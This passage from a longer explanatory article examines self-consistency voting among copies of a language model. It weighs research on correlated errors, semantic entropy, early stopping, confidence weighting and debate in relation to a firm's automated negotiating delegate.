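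Now suppose the question is whether the price includes freight, and each copy is again right 30% of the time. There is only one wrong answer, so all the wrong copies agree. A majority vote is right 16% of the time with five copies and less than 1% of the time with forty. By Condorcet's theorem, extra copies improve a majority vote between two answers only if each copy is right more than half the time. On an open question, the right answer only has to be more likely than each wrong one. If a wrong answer is more likely, extra samples make the vote worse, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents on hard science problems.

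How much wrong answers scatter can be measured. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, that chance is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1)/[n(n − 1)], summed over the wrong answers.

The three wrong totals in the example all differ, so C is 0. If two had been the same, C would have been 1/3.

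Althoubi drew eight samples per question from two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with its reasoning mode on and off. On maths problems with free numerical answers, two wrong answers to the same question matched between 10% and 59% of the time, depending on the test and the settings. On multiple-choice questions, they matched 59% to 77% of the time, whereas random picks from the three wrong options on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Switching on the reasoning mode made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons, so voting seems to benefit less from wrong answers being spread out in models that reason at length than it did in older models.

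### What sampling adds to recent models

In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, Google's biggest model in 2022, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model solved 56.5% of the problems when it answered each one once at temperature 0, and 74.4% when the most common of 40 sampled answers was used. Voting therefore removed about 41% of its errors. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the benefit.

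Recent models make fewer errors even with one sample. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. A second model picked the most consistent answer, instead of counting votes as Wang and colleagues did. Loo thinks the gain from fifteen samples was too small to justify using about 15 times as many tokens. But fifteen samples removed four-fifths of the errors, and a firm spending $41,500 could reasonably pay for that. The small size of the test is a better reason for caution, since a gain of 1.6 points on MATH-500 is at most eight problems.

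*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) used a larger set of 1,037 five-option questions from past papers of the American law school admission test. It compared the most common answer among five samples with the answer from the first sample. The table also shows each model's score from a separate baseline test, in which it answered the same questions once.

| Model | One sample, baseline test | First of five samples | Vote of five |
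|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.9% | 68.9% |

For the three large models, voting scores at most 0.2 points higher than single answers in the baseline test. For GPT-5, the vote corrected 18 of the first sample's 28 errors and introduced none, but that sample may have been unlucky, because single answers in the baseline did almost as well as the vote. The two small models gain between four and six points over both the first sample and the baseline, although the vote also overturned some of their correct answers. For the 7B model, it corrected 98 first answers and overturned 58 that had been right.

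Because models start from such different levels, the share of errors removed is a fairer measure than points gained. On MATH-500, Althoubi found that a vote among eight answers gained 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four others, removing a quarter of the errors in both cases. On four other tests, two of them also in maths, the share fell to 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones probably make even fewer errors that a vote could correct on exams like these. A delegate's work may be harder or messier than an exam, so the firm would have to measure the gain on its own documents.

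### Answers in free text

Counting votes requires answers that match exactly. Suppose the firm asks ten copies what the dealer wants in return for a lower price. "They'd come down if we paid this week" and "the price is flexible for fast payment" mean the same thing, but a program comparing text would count them as different answers.

One solution is to have the model compare the responses. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) describes this method, called universal self-consistency. A program puts all the responses into one new prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. On GSM8K, with eight samples from PaLM 2-L, this scored 90.2%, against 90.4% for an ordinary vote. It also works where no vote is possible. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers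 from 62.1% to 67.7%. With 16 samples, however, accuracy on GSM8K fell, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the model loses track of long prompts and counts imperfectly. Ordinary software is better at counting answers such as dates and prices.

A second approach groups the answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the groups to measure how uncertain a model is. A language model checks which answers imply one another, and answers that do so go into the same group. If a share p(c) of the samples falls into group c, a simple version of *semantic entropy* is

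H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the groups.

If all ten copies report that the dealer wants fast payment, the semantic entropy H is 0. If eight report fast payment, one a larger order and one a trade-in, H is 0.64. If the ten split four, three and three, H is 1.09. H does not choose an answer, but the program can return one from the largest group when H is low and pass the question to a person when H is high. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detects errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect wrong answers they call confabulations, which are arbitrary and so tend to change from sample to sample. But if all ten copies misunderstand the dealer in the same way, H is still 0.

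The third approach compares numerical representations of the responses. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025; AAAI 2026) describes a method that adds six specially trained tokens to the end of each response. It averages the model's internal values at those tokens to form an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the response's meaning. Training brings the embeddings of responses with the same answer closer together. The method then measures the similarity Sᵢⱼ of every pair, scores each response i by the average of exp(Sᵢⱼ/0.5) over the other responses, and returns the response with the highest score. The exponential gives more weight to similar responses, so a few odd ones hardly affect the result.

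On short answers, Latent Self-Consistency did about as well as an ordinary vote (72.3% against 72.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six tests), while universal self-consistency scored 67.7%. On long answers, its lead over universal self-consistency was under one point for all three models that Oh and Lee tested. Its main advantage is speed, since it added less than 1% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for universal self-consistency. But it needs access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents its delegate's model through an online service could not add it without the provider's help.

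### Stopping early

Most questions don't need a fixed number of samples. If the first five copies in a nine-copy vote agree, the last four cannot change the outcome. A program can draw samples a few at a time and continue only while the vote is close.

A common rule stops when one answer leads by k votes. If a copy is right with probability q and all wrong copies give the same answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

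P = 1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)ᵏ),

and the expected number of samples is k(2P − 1)/(2q − 1). Both formulas come from the gambler's ruin, a classic problem about two players who bet until one is broke. With k = 3, an easy decision with q = 0.98 takes 3.1 samples on average, and a close call with q = 0.65 takes 7.3.

The earlier example of 100 decisions had 60 easy offers (q = 0.98), 25 close calls (q = 0.65) and 15 that the model tends to misread (q = 0.20). The table compares three rules on that mix.

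| Rule | Samples used | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|
| Always run nine copies | 900 | 81 |
| Run up to nine, stop when one answer has five votes | 578 | 81 |
| Stop when one answer leads by three | 443 | 82 |

*Expected values, calculated from the formulas for each type of decision.*

The second rule always gives the same result as the first, with 36% fewer samples. The third uses about half as many samples as the first and gets slightly more decisions right, because it takes fewer samples on easy offers and more on close calls. It doesn't help with misread offers, where it stops after about five samples, nearly always on the wrong answer. The number of samples can be cut further when most questions are easy. Loo cites Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

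Drawing samples one after another takes longer than drawing them all at once, which matters if the dealer is waiting for a reply. The program can save time by running the first three in parallel. It also needs a limit on the number of samples, since some votes stay close however many it draws. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, asked a small model 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. It answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the real author, 42 times. A firm that sees such a split in its own votes should give the question to a person.

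Some stopping rules also use the model's confidence. Marina and colleagues describe one called ReASC, which accepts the first answer if the model's confidence passes a threshold and otherwise keeps sampling, giving confident answers more weight. However, Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that the probability a model gives to a response is a poor guide to which of several responses to the same prompt is right. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none reliably beat an unweighted count.

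Marina and colleagues had more success by training a small program to rank the candidate answers, using features such as how often each occurs and how typical it is. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, their ranker did better with 18 samples than a plain vote did with 99. The ranker was trained on questions with known answers, so a firm would need its own set of these. Althoubi trained a combination of six confidence signals on MATH-500, but it did not improve results on the other four tests.

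### A million steps without an error

The most striking success of voting is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where a language model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move ruins it.

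A model that made one error in a thousand moves would have practically no chance of finishing. Meyerson and colleagues therefore posed every move as a separate question and sampled answers until one led by three votes. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula above gives a chance of a wrong vote of about one in a billion per move, or one in a thousand for the whole puzzle. The system, built on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, made every move correctly.

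The steps suited voting unusually well. Each copy received the position of the disks, the previous move and a complete strategy, so it only had to apply a rule. Each step had one right move, and the program could compare answers exactly. A single copy was nearly always right. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could measure error rates in advance and use them to choose the model and the required lead.

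Errors were also mostly random. In two trial runs of GPT-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. Some shared errors appeared in the full run, and the program reduced them by discarding any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since a long answer to a simple question usually means the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting, and the researchers could not explain why a few steps were so much harder than the rest. They stress that their method tests *execution* (following a plan) and leaves *insight* (devising one) for future work.

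A firm can still use the idea of voting on small pieces. Suppose a delegate has to copy 20 details from a dealer's quotation, and each copy of the delegate gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Only 36% of copies will get all 20 right. If five copies vote on whole sheets, the firm gets a perfect sheet at most 65% of the time, because the sheets rarely match. If they vote on each detail separately, it gets a perfect sheet about 98% of the time. Shared errors would lower both figures, but voting on each detail would still work better.

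### Which of a delegate's tasks suit it

To use self-consistency in a delegate's work, the question must have a definite answer, the program must be able to tell when two answers match, and a single copy should usually be right. The third condition is stricter than necessary for open questions, as in the example of the scattered totals, but a firm seldom knows how its delegate's errors scatter and can much more easily test a single copy on old documents.

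| Task | Definite answer | Matching answers | Single copy usually right | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the delivery date from a quotation | Yes | Exact, in a fixed format | Very likely | Good |
| Work out the total cost of an offer | Yes | Exact, to the cent | Likely | Good, though a calculator is better |
| Identify what the dealer wants in return for a discount | Usually | By meaning | Likely if the dealer was clear | Fair |
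| Estimate what a used machine would sell for | Yes, but known only after a sale | Figures rarely coincide | Only approximately | Average the figures instead |
| Choose an opening bid or bargaining strategy | No | By meaning at best | Unknown | Poor |

*An assessment from the three conditions, not the result of an experiment.*

One copy may write the delivery date as "3 April 2027", another as "April 3" and a third as "03/04/2027", which an American reader would take as 4 March. The firm should ask for the year, month and day in a set order and reject any other format. If the quotation promises delivery "six weeks after the deposit clears", the copies should extract the six weeks and the condition, and ordinary software can calculate the date once the deposit clears.

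At the other end of the table, a bargaining strategy has no correct answer for the votes to converge on. Whether it is a good choice depends on the dealer's reservation price, which the firm does not know. The copies may still agree, because they share the same tendencies. The delegate described earlier was most likely to open at $38,000, so a large vote among its copies would almost always choose that figure, the same bid a single copy would make at temperature 0.

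## When copies agree on a wrong answer

In the packaging firm's trial on 50 old offers, the three copies agreed on 38. All three were right on 32 of those and wrong on six, an error rate of 16%. On the other 12, the majority was wrong five times, or 42%. Reviewing only the split votes would have been a good use of a manager's time, but it would have missed six of the 11 wrong answers.

Nobody seems to have published such figures for deals. Several recent studies have them for exam questions, where researchers can check every answer.

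### Self-consistent errors

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a mistake that the model keeps repeating. To test for one, the researchers take the model's answer at temperature 0 and draw 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If the first answer is wrong and all 15 samples have the same meaning, the error is self-consistent. If any sample differs in meaning, the error is inconsistent.

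They then tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how far samples differ in meaning, could detect each kind of error. The result is an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

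Suppose ten copies answer four questions for the packaging firm. The semantic entropies are 0 and 0.64 for the two questions they get right, and 0.33 and 1.09 for the two they get wrong. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairings of a wrong answer with a right one, so the AUROC is 0.75. If all ten copies had agreed on each wrong answer, both of those entropies would be 0. Each would tie with one right answer and fall below the other, and the AUROC would drop to 0.25.

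On SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistent errors and 0.46 for its self-consistent ones. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC for self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Much of this failure arises because Tan and colleagues defined self-consistent errors as those where the samples did not vary, so semantic entropy, which measures variation, was almost bound to miss them.

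Self-consistent errors were harder to detect even with methods that do not compare samples. When researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether its own answer was true, its replies had an AUROC of 0.76 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A small classifier that read the model's internal values did better, at 0.92 and 0.79. The errors therefore leave some trace inside the model, but a firm could use it only with access to those internal values and a set of questions with known answers.

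Tan and colleagues also counted errors in models of different sizes, from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A vote would therefore miss a larger share of a big model's mistakes. These models date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

### How often strong agreement is wrong

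The largest study of agreement is *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). It uses 265,000 samples that 53 students on a graduate computing course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1.0. Half the questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and half from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

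On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of the results. That answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Across all results, the most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 65% when the samples agreed less. Strong agreement therefore made an answer somewhat more trustworthy, but it was still wrong about half the time.

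Agreement predicted correctness better for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Its samples reached 80% agreement less often, in 62% of results, and the answer was then wrong 36% of the time, against about 68% otherwise. Ding found a similar pattern in a small check on Anthropic's models, with 48 questions and ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed strongly on 88% of the questions and were wrong on 36% of those. When samples from the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed strongly, they were wrong 20% of the time.

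The study has several weaknesses. Nobody logged which versions of the GPT-4.1 models the students used, or when, and Ding cannot recover this information. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Some GPQA questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct, so some right answers may have been counted as errors. To check whether the unrecorded versions mattered, Ding reran 48 questions with recorded versions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did (89% against 82% on average), although both models were right on 48% of the questions. Different versions therefore probably don't explain the excess agreement. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement predicts correctness less well in the larger model.

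Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, and both models chose option D too rarely whatever it contained. The test had only 48 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, if a firm asks copies to choose among dealers A to D, they may all favour the same place on the list.

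Copies agree on a wrong answer mainly because the model tends to give that answer to that question, and drawing more samples only makes the tendency clearer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For each question, they used other students' runs to estimate how often GPT-4.1 gives each answer, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. On GPQA Diamond, the simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in runs where the most common answer was wrong. On AIME they reproduced 59% to 78%, and differences between runs, such as the students' prompts, could account for the remainder. With five open-weight models and one fixed prompt, the simulations reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

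In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They asked each question in its original form and in three altered versions, for example with reordered options or new wording, and scored the consistency of the four answers from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions, one different answer lowers this score to 0.59, so their threshold of 0.8 in effect requires all four answers to match.

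Ninety percent of the answers passed that threshold, and 5.8% of those were wrong. Of the inconsistent answers that failed it, 33.7% were wrong, so a person who reviewed only those would be checking the group where errors were more common. But they would miss 60% of all the errors, because the consistent group was so much larger. As a model improves, its answers become more consistent and fewer of them are wrong, but its copies can still agree on most of the remaining mistakes.

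### Worse on most questions, better on average

Voting should lower accuracy on questions where copies often agree on a wrong answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna measured how often this happens. Two small models answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times, and Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote among all 64 on each question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. It still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

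Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions, because the typical gain can be larger than the typical loss. Suppose that on six out of ten questions, a single copy is right 20% of the time and most copies give the same wrong answer. A large vote nearly always returns that wrong answer, so accuracy on those six falls to about zero, a loss of 20 points each. On the other four, a single copy is right 60% of the time, and a large vote raises this to nearly 100%, a gain of 40 points each. The average rises from 36% to about 40%.

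Voting can also raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. It does harm when a wrong answer is the most common one. The right answer then has less than half the samples, so the loss is less than 50 percentage points. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common. With four options, that can happen with just over 25% of the samples, so the gain can be almost 75 points. Bahuguna observed losses of up to 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and gains of up to 66 and 70.

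The count of harmed questions includes trivial cases, such as a question where only one sample in 50 is right and voting lowers accuracy from 2% to zero. For a firm that makes many decisions of similar value, average accuracy is a better guide than this count, unless the firm can tell in advance which decisions a vote would damage.

Bahuguna tried to use agreement to identify the questions that voting gets wrong. A program drew eight samples and accepted the most common answer if at least 75% of them gave it. Otherwise, it held a vote of 64. This took about a third fewer samples than always voting with 64, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points. Agreement was therefore useful for deciding when to stop sampling, but it did not identify the questions that voting gets wrong. Both models, Llama and Qwen, are small and neither reasons at length. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely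 above the 25% it would get by guessing, so the Qwen results are better evidence.

### What reasoning changes

Most leading models now reason at length before they answer. In tests with two Qwen3 models, Althoubi found that switching reasoning on made wrong answers to the same question more likely to match, even though the weights stayed the same. Althoubi calls the chance of such a match the *collision index*.

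Suppose eight copies calculate the total cost of the dealer's offer, and three get the right answer, $44,010.20. With reasoning off, two copies leave out the discount and the other three each make a different mistake. The five wrong answers form ten pairs, one of which matches, so the collision index is 0.1. The right total wins with three votes, and the most common wrong total gets two. With reasoning on, three copies are again right, but four leave out the discount and one makes another mistake. Six of the ten pairs of wrong answers now match, so the index is 0.6, and the wrong total wins by four votes to three.

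The index rose in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons (two model sizes on five tests), typically by about 0.13. Reasoning also reduces the number of mistakes, so the index might have risen only because the questions a model still gets wrong have a more tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, since each question had only eight samples, so the evidence rests on the consistency of the increases. All the results come from a single family of models.

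Concentrated errors alone would make voting worse. But reasoning also reduced what Althoubi calls the "danger zone", the questions on which fewer than half the samples are right and a vote can easily fail. This zone shrank in all ten comparisons, from an average of 37% of questions to 14%. The two effects roughly offset each other, which helps explain why voting removed a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 for both reasoning models and others.

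With reasoning on, agreement between copies became slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For the smaller Qwen3 model, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four tests combined. A principal with a reasoning delegate will therefore see fewer mistakes, but the copies will probably agree more often on those that remain.

How concentrated the errors are also determines when agreement can prove an answer right. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives an exact condition. It depends on a ratio, L, which is the share of all samples that are wrong divided by the share that give the most common wrong answer. If 60% of samples are wrong and 20% give the most common wrong answer, L is 3. No wrong answer can have more than 1/L of the samples. If a firm knew that L was at least 3 on every question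 of a given type, any answer with more than a third of a large vote would therefore have to be right.

In tests on models that read charts, the median L on questions where the vote went wrong was only 1.3 to 1.5. Agreement would have had to exceed roughly 70% to rule out a typical error, and half of the errors would have required more. When the choice is to accept or decline, there is only one wrong answer, so L is 1 and even a unanimous vote can't rule out an error.

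### Weighting votes by confidence

An ordinary vote counts a hesitant copy and a confident one equally. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes an alternative. The program obtains a confidence score from the model for each sample, rescales the scores, and returns the answer a that maximises

Σ cᵢ × 1(aᵢ = a),

which is the formula for a plain vote with each vote multiplied by cᵢ, the rescaled confidence of sample i. Suppose three copies read the "ex works" clause as including delivery, with a weight of 0.15 each, and two read it correctly, with a weight of 0.275 each. The correct reading wins by 0.55 to 0.45. In its original tests, this method matched or beat a plain vote with fewer samples.

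Althoubi's results suggest that such reversals are rare. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement over plain voting. Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted answer was right in 56.3% of cases. The two sets of results are compatible because Althoubi fixed the number of samples at eight and looked for higher accuracy, whereas the main attraction of weighting is that it might need fewer samples.

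Weighting votes by confidence can correct a wrong majority only if the copies that are right are more confident than the copies that are wrong *on the same question*. Bahuguna tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by comparing the probability the model gave its chosen option letter with that of the next most likely letter. Across the whole test, 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones passed a high threshold, so confidence carried a little information about which questions the model had got right. But Bahuguna found no clear difference between right and wrong samples for the same question. Even in samples that contradicted the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next, apparently because the model's reasoning had settled the choice before it wrote the letter.

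### What a principal can infer from agreement

The table compares error rates when samples agreed strongly with error rates when they did not.

| Model and questions | Source | Share with strong agreement | Wrong when agreement was strong | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | Zhang, Gondara and Novikova | 90% | 6% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPQA Diamond | Ding | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
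| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | Ding | 77% | 48% | about 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | Bahuguna | 30% | 47% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond | Bahuguna | 18% | 71% | 68% |

*Strong agreement means a consistency score of at least 0.8 in the first row, at least 80% of samples in the next two, and at least 75% in the last two. Some percentages follow from the published figures by simple arithmetic.*

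In every row except Llama's, answers with weaker agreement were wrong much more often. Disagreement among copies is therefore a useful warning, and the firm needs only a few extra samples to detect it. Even when copies agreed strongly, the error rate ranged from 6% to 71% depending on the model and the questions, so agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

A firm can find out where its own delegate falls in that range only by checking unanimous decisions against known outcomes, which Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend doing before relying on agreement in a new field. The packaging firm's 38 unanimous offers had an error rate of 16%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 30%. A manager should therefore review a random sample of the unanimous decisions as well as the split votes, and probably every unanimous decision that involves a large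 sum.

The firm can also challenge a unanimous answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested this on medical exam questions. Eight samples of a small model agreed immediately on 746 questions from one exam, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On a harder, expert-level test, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A program then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and prompted the model to reconsider. Depending on the model and the test, this changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

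At rates in the middle of those ranges, the challenge would overturn about 20 of the 100 wrong answers and 28 of the 646 right ones. About 40% of the overturned answers would have been wrong, compared with 13% of all unanimous answers, so they would be worth having a person check. But about 80 wrong answers would survive the challenge.

All of these tests concern facts. Copies share their aims as well as their knowledge, so the fact that they agree a deal is good does not show that they are loyal to the principal.

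## Whether varied prompts, discussion or other models make votes more independent

A principal can also try to stop the voters from making the same mistakes. The packaging firm could give each copy different instructions, let the copies discuss the offer before they vote, or bring in other models. Each remedy should lower the error correlation ρ and so raise the effective number of votes. But each also changes how often a single voter is right, and a small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit. By the beta-binomial formula, three voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a majority that is right 80.5% of the time at ρ = 0.7 and 82.5% at ρ = 0.4. If the remedy that lowers ρ to 0.4 also lowers each voter's accuracy to 78%, the majority is still right only 80.5% of the time.

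### Different instructions for each copy

Nitarach tested varied instructions in AIMO 3, a competition in which programs solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Nitarach's program ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, eight times on each problem and took a vote on the answers. The original prompt asked for step-by-step work with planning and checking. Three alternatives told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and apply a standard technique. The reason for varying the prompts was that copies using different methods should make different mistakes.

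| Instructions for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All original | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five original, three alternative | 40 |
| Three original, five alternative | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All "work backwards" | 39 |
| All "small cases first" | 37 |
| All "classify" | 36 |

Nitarach gives two reasons for the lack of benefit. First, at a temperature of 1.0 the copies already take different routes with the same prompt, so varied prompts add little. Second, the alternative prompts' scores on their own suggest they are weaker, so each one that replaces the original lowers average accuracy. To check this, Nitarach cut the temperature to 0.5, where varied prompts should help most. The original prompt alone then solved 38 problems, and the even mix solved 36.

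The second reason is more convincing than the first. Nitarach's direct evidence that the attempts were already uncorrelated is the negative values of ρ, which are an artefact of the formula. The scores are also noisy. The 21 baseline runs ranged from 34 to 42, and most of the alternatives had only one run. A prompt that told copies to start by writing code scored 41, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it. The experiment therefore rules out a large gain from varied prompts but could easily have missed a gain of one problem. Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, lowered the score by about eight problems.

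*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows the loss of accuracy more clearly, in a study of AI judges. Five small open-weight models decided which of two responses was better, each using two prompts, one for comparing the responses directly and one for rating both first. On 400 pairs of responses, the five direct judges were worth 2.8 independent votes, and their majority was right 70.5% of the time. Adding the five rating judges raised the effective number of votes to 3.75 but lowered the majority's accuracy to 60.3%. Some of that drop occurred because ten judges can tie and the researchers counted ties as wrong. Even if half of the ties had gone the right way, the ten would have scored only about 67%. The rating judges were right about 60% of the time, against 66% for the direct judges, and their extra independence did not make up for their lower accuracy.

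*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, also found that a new prompt added little variety compared with a new model family. Its 21 judge configurations were together worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

### Discussion before the vote

In a debate among copies, each copy answers alone, reads the others' answers, and then answers again, usually for two or more rounds. A vote settles the final answer. A copy that overlooked the deposit clause may notice it when another copy mentions it, but the copies may also persuade one another of a mistake.

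*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote without discussion, using five copies of a small model on seven tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the vote 76.9%, and the best of nine debate set-ups 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Most of the benefit that earlier work had credited to debate came from having several answers to count. Longer debates tended to do worse. When every Qwen copy read all the others' answers, the average was 73.8% with two rounds of debate and 70.5% with five.

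They explain this with a model that resembles a classic urn problem. Suppose a copy's view of the "ex works" clause is an urn with six balls for the right reading and four for the wrong one. The copy answers by drawing a ball at random, and for every answer it reads, it adds a ball of that kind. If the other copies have the same urn, 60% of the answers they send will be right on average. After reading n answers, the expected share of right balls is

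(6 + 0.6n)/(10 + n) = 0.6,

the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. In any one debate the copies may drift towards the right reading or away from it, but neither direction is favoured. They do, however, drift together, because they are all reading the same answers. Debate in this model leaves individual accuracy unchanged and raises ρ, which is bad for a vote.

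The model assumes that copies count answers without judging the reasons behind them, so it leaves out what might make debate useful. It also seems to overestimate the benefit of debate in at least one case. On simple arithmetic, Qwen copies that voted without discussion were right 99% of the time. With a two-round debate, this fell to 76%, below the 81% of a single copy, which suggests that discussion did harm.

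Debate did better than a silent vote on some questions of fact. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies roles such as doctor and psychologist, the best form of debate reached 84.2% on medical questions, against 82.4% for a silent vote. On school maths, copies with roles did worse in every form of debate than in a silent vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found a similar split when it compared ways of ending a debate. Requiring consensus improved results by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, while voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning tasks. Perhaps it is easier for a copy to recognise a fact that another copy has recalled than to find an error in its calculation.

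Debate also gives each copy a second look at the question, which might help even if reading the other copies' answers doesn't. Bertalanič and Fortuna separated the two effects by having copies read one another's answers, only their own earlier answers, or, as a placebo, answers to unrelated questions. On maths problems with awkward numbers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 10% to about 26% with debate and 28% when copies reread their own answers. The two methods came within five percentage points of each other on all three of the study's tests, so almost all the gain came from reconsidering the question.

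Debate made the answers more alike. On the maths problems, the measure of agreement between copies rose from 0.51 to 0.78, and thirty debating copies had about as much variety in their answers as 1.8 independent ones, compared with six for thirty copies that each reread their own work. This measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so low variety is not always a fault, but debate brought no extra accuracy. Having each copy read fewer of the others doesn't solve the problem, because agreement depended roughly on the total number of answers each copy read. Reading one other copy for six rounds had much the same effect as reading two for three. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective copy as rereading. If the packaging firm wants its copies to think again about an offer, it should let each one reread its own answer and then vote.

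### When copies divide up the work

Copies can also split a job. One might check the dealer's price, another the warranty and a third the delivery terms. The risk is that each copy does its part well but none checks whether the whole deal is acceptable.

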